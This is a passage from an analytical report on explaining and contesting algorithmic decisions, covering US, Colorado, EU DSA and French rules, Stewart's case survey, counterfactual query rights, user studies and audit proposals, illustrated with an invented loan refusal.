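The US rules for Medicare Advantage go further in one respect, because they govern the decision as well as the letter explaining it. Since January 2024 they have expressly required insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's own circumstances, including her medical history, her physician's recommendations and the clinical notes.

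In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, said that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end her care based on that prediction alone. The insurer has to look at her condition first. For example, it can't stop paying for a patient who still can't walk just because similar patients usually go home after 17 days.

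The rules on notices are weaker. An insurer that refuses to cover care must give specific reasons in its notice. But when it stops covering care in a nursing facility, its first notice mainly tells the patient when coverage ends and how to appeal. The insurer must send a detailed explanation, including facts specific to the patient, once the patient asks an independent reviewer to look at the case.

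A patient thus has to contest the decision before she gets a detailed explanation of it. The insurer doesn't have to write one for people who agree that they are ready to go home, but people who give up because the first notice gave them nothing to argue with don't get one either.

The figures Potter cites on refusals and appeals are from 2023, before the rule applied, so they can't show whether it has helped. A fall in refusals wouldn't be enough to show that either, since an insurer could make fewer wrong decisions and still explain the remaining ones badly.

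### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 and repealed it two years later, before it took effect. The law would have required an organisation that used AI in deciding against someone to state the main reason or reasons for the decision and how much the AI system had contributed. That person would also have been able to correct wrong data and appeal.

*Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the repeal to complaints from industry and the federal government that the law was too prescriptive. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the state's attorney general had already confirmed, after a federal lawsuit, that he would not enforce the law over the summer.

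Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act on 14 May 2026. It is due to apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The new law mostly requires disclosure. It dropped the earlier duties to assess a system's impact and to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset*, 2026).

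Colorado's AI law covers tools that "materially influence" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. The deployer must disclose the tool before using it. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer must explain the tool's role and offer meaningful human review, according to DLA Piper (2026). Particle News' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* adds that the explanation is due within 30 days, that deployers must keep records for three years, and that people can ask for corrections where this is commercially reasonable.

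An explanation of the tool's role can be accurate without being specific to the applicant, which is also the problem with the first half of Article 86. For example, "The tool produced a score, which our staff considered" would fit every refused applicant. The 2024 law's "principal reasons" were closer to what an applicant needs, but experience with credit notices shows that "late payments" may be enough to satisfy such wording.

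How specific the disclosures must be depends largely on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. The rules could interpret a tool's role in a particular decision as including the facts that affected its output, or they could accept a standard sentence. The rights to correct data and obtain human review may be more useful than the explanation, since a person who sees "three late payments" in her data can have somebody reconsider the case without learning anything about the model.

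### Millions of reasons a day

The largest test of giving reasons for individual decisions is on social media. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to send a statement of reasons when they remove or demote a post, suspend an account or stop payments because content is illegal or breaks their terms. The statement must give the facts and circumstances the platform relied on, the law or term it applied, and why the content broke it. It must also mention any use of automated tools and explain how to object.

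The article requires the information to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". The information must also be good enough for the person to use her rights of redress, and few other laws state the purpose of giving reasons so clearly.

All but the smallest platforms must also send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed its first 100 days in *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database*. Eight large social media platforms submitted 353 million statements in that time, about 3.5 million a day. The database has since grown by billions. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) covers 1.58 billion statements from eight months around the 2024 European elections.

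The statements in the database are numerous but not very precise. Trujillo and colleagues found that platforms only partly followed the database's structure and that a considerable share of the entries were inconsistent, with X's the most inconsistent. Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues studied 131 million statements from November 2023 for *Automated Transparency* (2024) and concluded that the database's design left platforms a great deal of discretion over how much to reveal, and that compliance remained a problem. Readers could learn little more from one of the original categories, "scope of platform service", than that the platform did not want the post.

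The study of the election period found no clear change in moderation around the vote. It could not determine whether the platforms had changed nothing or the database had failed to show a change. This is a serious limitation, because the database is meant to make moderation visible.

These studies are better evidence about the database than about the messages people receive. The database's copies of those messages don't include the posts, so a researcher can see that a platform cited its rule on nudity but not whether the picture contained nudity. The message sent to the user may also be more specific than the copy.

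A short reason can be enough when the person can see the evidence. If a platform removes one photograph and cites its nudity rule, the mother who posted it can reply that it shows breastfeeding. The loan applicant can't respond this way, because the fact that led to her rejection is in a file she hasn't seen. Someone with 4,000 posts has a similar problem if the platform suspends her account and says only "You repeatedly broke our rules on spam", because she has to guess which posts it meant.

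People can enforce the duty in court. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken Article 17 when it limited the visibility of the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, without properly telling him why. But few users will sue over a hidden post. The Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta had breached the related duty to handle complaints, because Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not seem to let users respond to decisions with an explanation or evidence.

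### The costs of individual reasons

If an employee spent one minute on each of the 3.5 million daily statements, the eight platforms would need more than 7,000 people working eight-hour days. A law can't realistically require people to write reasons on that scale, but it can require the software to record what triggered each decision, such as the sentence or the part of the picture, and include this in the message. This is cheap if engineers plan for it, but expensive to add to an old system whose rules nobody can trace.

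When a bank or benefits agency gives reasons for an individual decision, most of the cost comes after it sends the letter. An applicant told of "three late payments" may telephone, send documents and expect somebody to read them. This is mostly the cost of correcting the organisation's own mistakes, though deployers sometimes count it as a cost of explanation. A fair comparison with a standard letter would also include the cost of calls from people who don't understand the standard letter.

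### Gaming the criteria

Organisations also worry that people will exploit what they learn. France's family benefits fund, the Cnaf, uses a model to score recipients and select them for checks. When somebody requested the model, the Cada agreed that publishing the variables and weights would help fraudsters avoid checks, but it approved the release of models no longer in use.

The Cnaf has since weakened its case for secrecy. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, reports that the fund published the source code of its current algorithm on 15 January 2026. According to a brief by the group, the fund was still defending the secrecy of the current code in court five days later. The group is suing the fund, so it has an interest in making the fund look inconsistent. The publication of this model, which the Cnaf introduced at the start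 of 2026, suggests that the fund considered the risk acceptable, though it does not prove that disclosure is harmless.

The risk of gaming also depends on what the deployer reveals, and is much higher for the rules that select people for inspection than for the facts behind a decision already made. If recipients knew that a change in declared income raised their score, a dishonest one might declare the same income every month. But a recipient who is told she must repay money because she did not declare her wages for March learns nothing about avoiding checks that she couldn't have guessed.

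Some criteria also encourage behaviour the organisation wants, and others are hard to game. An applicant who learns that a bank counts late payments against her may start to pay on time. If a school learns that Sciences Po Bordeaux compares pupils with their class average, it still can't raise all of them above that average.

### Longer letters that say no more

A law that lists the topics an explanation must cover encourages organisations to use a template with a paragraph on each. Under the French decree, an agency could write one page about the algorithm's contribution and another about its operations, both identical for everybody, and put the person's data in a table at the end. Even text that is about the person can be too long to follow, as the Danish farmers' letters were. Language models make such letters cheaper to produce, and can vary the wording so that standard text is harder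 to recognise.

Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring one sentence that states which recorded fact most affected the decision, where that fact came from, and what the result would have been without it, instead of requiring a list of subjects. The deployer would still have some choice about which fact to name, as the different comparison groups for the loan showed, but much less room to pad the explanation.

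A regulator could also check letters in bulk by taking 200 refusals from one deployer, removing every passage that has the same meaning in all of them, and reading what remains. For the invented bank, the remainder might be "three late payments" and "0.66", or only the applicant's name and address. The DSA's database is large enough for a similar check, but platforms must remove personal data from their statements before submitting them, so the regulator would need to ask the platforms for the messages that users received.

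## Giving people evidence and tests of their own

A law can require a bank to give a reason, but the bank still writes it. If the reason is false, or the bank took it from a false record, the applicant needs a way to find out that doesn't rely on the bank's account. She could check the recorded facts, run the model with different facts, or compare her result with other people's. Stewart calls these verification, testing and comparison, and argues that people should be able to do all three without suing first.

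### Five points where a challenge can fail

Each of the five ways a challenge can fail on Stewart's list needs a different remedy.

| Failure | What it would look like in the loan example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The bank refuses her and gives no reason. | A duty to explain |
| Explanation without evidence | The bank cites late payments, but she can't check how many it counted or whether they changed the result. | Access to evidence |
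| Evidence without a forum | She can prove that she paid late once, but nobody at the bank hears complaints. | A duty to hear appeals |
| A forum without standards | A reviewer hears her, but may reject her appeal for any reason. | Published standards and past decisions |
| Standards without remedies | The reviewer agrees with her, but her file still records three late payments. | A duty to correct the mistake |

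Most research and regulation has dealt with opacity. The main-factor letter solves that problem and leaves the applicant with the next one.

### The survey of legal cases

Stewart's 168 cases date from 2012 to 2025 and concern decisions about jobs, housing, health care, policing, benefits and credit, as well as the liability of online platforms. Of the 120 that had ended, people won nearly all of those in which they had evidence about the system, but only 1 of the 11 in which they had none. In that case, California's unemployment agency locked out large numbers of people in a search for fraud, then gave way after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

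The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. People with evidence won more than 90% of the time, whether the explanation was detailed, partial or missing. People lost all four cases in which they had a detailed explanation but no evidence.

These figures don't show that access to evidence caused the wins, and Stewart does not claim that they do. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already seems strong, as Stewart acknowledges. In borderline cases, Stewart also recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. A case could therefore be counted as having access partly because it was strong.

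The counts also come from one researcher and are slightly inconsistent. The discussion lists three failed cases as having access to evidence, but the appendix lists them as having none. By the appendix's count, people without evidence won 1 case in 14, which hardly changes the overall result.

How the survey defines success matters more. Many of its cases are enforcement actions by government agencies, which can demand documents that a refused applicant can't. It also counts the Dutch childcare benefits affair and England's A-level grades as successes with full access to evidence. The Dutch government resigned and the English students got their teachers' grades, but hardly any of the parents or students won by testing the decision made about them.

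Evidence also doesn't help if the law bars the complaint. All six platform cases failed even though the courts had examined the algorithms, because, in Stewart's account, American law shields platforms from liability. The argument for a right to evidence therefore rests on fairness, since people shouldn't lose a claim because they couldn't get the evidence.

### Letting the applicant run the model

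Stewart's main proposal is a right to *counterfactual interrogation*. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the model. She could change the facts and run it up to 50 times. Each time she would see the score, how uncertain it was and how it ranked against other applicants, but not the formula or anyone else's data. The deployer would have to provide the version of the model used to decide her case.

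Stewart gives the example of Maria, a 58-year-old engineer. A hiring model scores her 0.42, below the required 0.60, and rejects her. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This result would give her grounds for an appeal in which the employer had to justify the difference, though it would not get her the job.

Huang and Grote also want people to be able to test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, so that people don't have to depend on the ones a deployer chooses. Huang and Grote don't say how many. They imagine an applicant called Kenji, who learns that one more year of experience would have got him the job. It may also be true that he would have got it if he were white, but the employer won't volunteer that, so he needs to be able to test it himself.

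The woman refused a loan might run these queries:

| Late payments | Income | Estimate | What she learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €30,000 | 0.66 | The test version reproduces her refusal. |
| 1 | €30,000 | 0.74 | With her true record, the bank would have lent. |
| 2 | €30,000 | 0.70 | Removing only one of the false entries would not have been enough. |
| 3 | €35,000 | 0.71 | A higher income would have been enough, which doesn't help her find the error. |

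The query with one late payment could expose the error even if the bank never showed her the file. When she enters what she knows to be true, the estimate is 0.74 instead of 0.66, so something on file must be wrong. If she then starts again from the values on file and replaces only her income, the estimate stays at 0.66, so the late payments are the only remaining explanation.

She could do the same with a bigger model. Suppose it uses 64 facts and one of them is wrong. She replaces half of them with the true values, and whether the estimate changes tells her which half contains the error. Repeating this finds the error in six queries. But she would have to know all 64 facts as the bank measures them, including her average balance over two years. It would be far easier for the bank to show her the file, as Huang and Grote recommend for errors of this kind. She would then need only one query,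 to find out whether the correction changes the result.

Stewart also wants regulators to specify a standard set of tests, which would take 10 to 15 of the 50 queries. These would vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the form of a name or the format of a date. They would miss the error in the loan example because late payments are supposed to matter, so the applicant would have to think of testing late payments herself.

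### Errors that no query reveals

A query shows what the model would do with different facts, but not which facts are true. The applicant can do little with the figure of 0.74 unless she has a letter from her lender confirming that she paid late once.

People also can't test a fact that the model has no input for. A man who paid late because his employer's payroll system failed could set his late payments to zero and get a better estimate, but his file is correct in recording them. No query lets him enter the reason he paid late, so he can explain it only to a person.

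Huang and Grote describe a case where querying a model only partly helps someone. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The model relies on a reasonable pattern, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and people with it tend to have too much iron. If he learns that his diet produced the prediction, he can explain why the pattern doesn't apply to him. To do that, he has to think of asking about his diet and know a fair amount about iron and anaemia.

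Queries are better at exposing discrimination, but a person may need a lot of them. A model might reject a woman who would have succeeded as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race. To discover this, she has to test changing her race and sex together as well as separately. Three characteristics with two values each give seven possible changes to test, and six give 63, which is more than Stewart's limit. If the model uses postcodes but not race, she can't change her race in a query and has to guess that her postcode stands in for it.

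Some errors lie in how the model treats applicants in general. If it underestimates how likely people who have recently changed jobs are to repay, one of them could enter a longer time in her job and see the estimate rise. She still wouldn't know whether the rise was justified, because that depends on how often such people repay. If a loan officer made the final decision, querying the model would show how the score changes but not what the officer thought of the score.

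### Gaming, privacy and cost

Fifty queries can be enough to work out a simple model completely. The loan applicant already knows that her file gives 0.66, so one query with a single late payment and another with €1,000 more income would give her the bank's entire formula. For any straight-line model with 40 facts, 41 well-chosen queries are enough. Stewart argues that 50 queries are too few to work out how a complicated model behaves, but this is plausible only if the model combines many facts that affect one another.

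How much harm this does depends on whether applicants can lie about the facts. An applicant might exaggerate her income once she knows how much she needs, but she can't easily delete a late payment that a lender has reported. The bank could limit the harm by answering only "approve" or "refuse", though an applicant would then learn less about how close she came.

To show that gaming is manageable, Stewart points out that since 1968 American housing groups have sent out pairs of applicants who differ in race or another protected characteristic. But these applicants are trained testers, so their work doesn't show how refused applicants would behave if they could test a model themselves. For fraud detection, where the incentive to cheat is greatest, Stewart would give access only through licensed representatives, so a parent in the position of the Dutch families would have to find one.

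Answers to queries can also leak sensitive information or let someone reconstruct the model. Huang and Grote note that the technical protections work only if the number of queries is limited. A lower limit makes a person less likely to find the evidence she needs.

Deployers could cheat too, by making the test version behave better than the real one, as carmakers have done in emissions tests. The applicant can check that her unchanged file still gives 0.66, but she can't tell whether the real system would give the same answers as the test version for changed files. Stewart suggests unannounced checks by regulators and penalties for treating test queries differently.

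The software itself should be fairly cheap. Stewart estimates that it would add less than 10% to the cost of deploying a system, based partly on a comparison with credit-report disputes. Americans file about 8 million of these a year, and each costs $5 to $10 to handle. But they may be cheap because nobody spends long on them, as Rebecca Sheppard's case suggests. Reading the evidence that people generate with the software would cost more than generating it.

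Neither Stewart nor Huang and Grote report a trial of these proposals.

### Who could use the tests

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes an experiment that gives some idea of which errors people can find. The researchers showed 8,860 adults five invented credit applications. The algorithm had wrongly refused three of the applicants. In one case it used a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In another it relied too heavily on a single fact, and in the third it ignored relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

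More than 90% of people challenged the refusal based on the false account, whichever explanation they saw. Fewer challenged the other errors. Among people who saw only a list of the data available to the algorithm, 77% challenged the refusal that relied on one fact and 51% challenged the one that ignored the income. Among people who got a fuller explanation that included the exact decision rule, about 59% and 31% did so. Belton and colleagues suggest that these people may have checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of whether the rule was sound. They were still more confident than the first group that they could challenge a wrong decision.

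This is encouraging for the loan applicant, who would probably notice two extra late payments if the bank showed them to her. But the experiment made errors easy to spot, because participants knew there might be some and saw the true facts on the same screen as the recorded ones. They didn't have to find a document or persuade a reviewer. They also couldn't run queries, so the results don't show how well people would use queries.

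Many people would need help. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache, who knows her own habits but not which of them matters until a doctor asks the right questions. They propose case workers who know the model, the law and earlier disputes. For *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to design an interface for understanding and contesting a system that detects welfare fraud. Designing for counsellors makes sense because a counsellor can learn a tool once and use it for many clients, but paying enough counsellors would cost far more than the software.

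### What people ask for

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people for *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* in the summer of 2023. All had let their homes to tourists, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Seven knew little about AI, seven knew something and seven knew a lot. Each read a fictional letter in which their own city accused them of an illegal holiday rental, threatened a penalty of up to €21,750 and mentioned that it used AI. They then saw an information sheet based on a system that Amsterdam had planned but had not used as of January 2024.

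All 21 participants wanted to know first why the system had flagged them. The sheet listed influences such as "street code +3.87", which was an answer in a way, but one participant, who wanted to know which rule they had broken, responded, "Don't give me these numbers." In most of the situations they imagined, participants cared about the evidence, not the model. Some questioned the algorithm only when they imagined never having let the home, because it is hard to prove that something didn't happen.

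People who knew little about AI mostly weren't interested in how the system worked, since they wouldn't know what to do with the information. Those who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to challenge the weights and how the city had developed the model. Participants generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen, and many also wanted an independent third party. They thought a challenge to the system itself would work better if the people affected acted together.

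Participants also widely agreed that correcting the system's mistakes shouldn't be their job. One suggested that the city contact people to discuss the suspicion before sending any warning.

All the participants had university degrees, and none was facing a real penalty. A few admitted that they wouldn't have read the information sheet outside the interview. If graduates respond this way, a query tool offered without any help would do very little for people like the Idaho participants who couldn't read their budget notices.

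### Systems designed for objections

In *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions*, Henin and Le Métayer propose that people should be able to dispute a decision by appealing to a stated norm, meaning an independent standard for a good decision. A justification has to show that refusing the applicant was right by that standard, whereas an explanation helps her understand how the model produced 0.66.

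Suppose the bank's norm is "we lend to people whose true circumstances give an estimate above 0.70". The applicant can argue that she meets it, and the bank can't answer by repeating that the model gave 0.66. A stated norm also limits what a reviewer can do, which addresses Stewart's problem of a forum without standards. But this depends on the norm's wording, which the bank would presumably choose. If the norm is "we lend to people whose file gives an estimate above 0.70", the bank was justified in refusing her, even though her file contained false entries.

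Kars Alfrink, who also worked on the holiday rental interviews, and other colleagues have developed the idea of *contestable AI by design*, meaning systems that stay open to human intervention from planning to daily use. According to Yurrita and colleagues, Alfrink's group reviewed earlier research and identified five features of these systems, including built-in safeguards, and six development practices, including ones that bring out disagreements about the design. A later study by the group examined obstacles in public administration and found that civil servants had limited capacity and their organisations limited resources.

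For the bank, this approach could include asking applicants to confirm their records before the model runs. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) draws a list of questions for designers from administrative law, including whether an algorithmic review would simply produce the same decision. It would in the loan example, and confirming the records first would also avoid that problem.

### Rules that change the deployer's incentives

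A bank has little incentive to build any of this on its own, because better-informed applicants are more likely to complain. Four procedural rules could create that incentive.

| Rule | Main cost | Gaming and privacy | Who can use it | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a record made at the time of the decision | Keeping old versions of the model in working order | The deployer may record the score but not what staff thought; a leak would expose more data | Courts, regulators and anyone reviewing the case | Earnest must do so under its Massachusetts settlement |
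| Treat an unexplained refusal as invalid | Deciding cases again, including those that were right | Deployers may add standard text to be safe | Mainly people who can go to court | France voids fully automated decisions that don't mention the algorithm |
| Make the deployer prove its case | Investigating disputes | Some people will send false documents | Anyone with some initial evidence | German courts now presume that a score led to a refusal that soon followed it |
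| Check samples of reasons against the model | Auditors' time | Deployers may prepare for checks they expect; auditors see personal files | Regulators, on behalf of people who never complain | Housing testers do something similar, though without access to a model |

Records of decisions take up little space. If a bank stores 500 numbers for each of a million applications, at eight bytes per number, it needs four gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A reason that staff write months later may be invented to fit the outcome, but a reviewer can compare it with a record made on the day of the decision. Stewart proposes that deployers keep records for three years, and that the presumption should favour the person affected if a deployer can't produce the original model. Otherwise, a deployer with something to hide would benefit from losing the model.

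**Invalidity** helps some people much more than others. If an agency stops a woman's benefit without explanation and a court declares the decision void, she keeps the benefit. But if a bank's refusal to lend to her is void, she still has no loan, and the bank only has to decide again. For refusals, the rule would need a deadline or a payment to put much pressure on organisations. It also doesn't address false reasons, since a letter that cites her income when the model counted her late payments still contains an explanation. Even for missing text, French courts have almost never annulled a decision.

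**Shifting the burden of proof** would have required the credit bureaus in Sheppard's case to show how they had verified the debt, instead of only saying that they had. In the loan example, once the applicant sends her lender's letter, the bank would have to prove that the other two late payments were hers or ignore them. Stewart would also shift the burden when a query shows a large unexplained difference, so Maria's employer would have to justify the effect of her graduation year.

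Giving letters this weight could encourage people to forge them. In the earlier example of 1,000 refused applicants, 60 of the 69 people with a lender's letter had been wrongly refused, or 87%. If another 81 people forged one, the share would fall to 60 out of 150, or 40%. The bank could restore the letters' value as evidence by confirming each one with the lender named on it. That takes time, but the bank should have made this sort of check before relying on the entries. The German presumption dates only from October 2026 and covers only whether the score mattered, so it provides no evidence yet about how well a broader rule would work.

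**Audits of reasons** use the same method as a query. An auditor picks a letter that gives late payments as the reason for refusal, sets them to zero in the stored file and runs the model again. In the loan example, the estimate rises to 0.78, above the 0.70 cut-off, so the stated reason made the difference. If the estimate had stayed below 0.70, the letter might still have been accurate, because several facts can together lead to a refusal, but the auditor would have reason to question the bank.

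The samples can be small. If 5% of a bank's letters give a false reason, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% do, an auditor needs about 300 letters for the same chance.

However, an auditor who compares letters only with the model would have passed the loan applicant's letter, because her file did record three late payments and the model did count them against her. To catch the error in her file, the auditor has to ask some applicants whether the recorded facts are true, as the FTC did in its study of credit reports. At the 5% rate of potentially costly errors in that study, an auditor who phoned 60 refused applicants would find about three with such errors.
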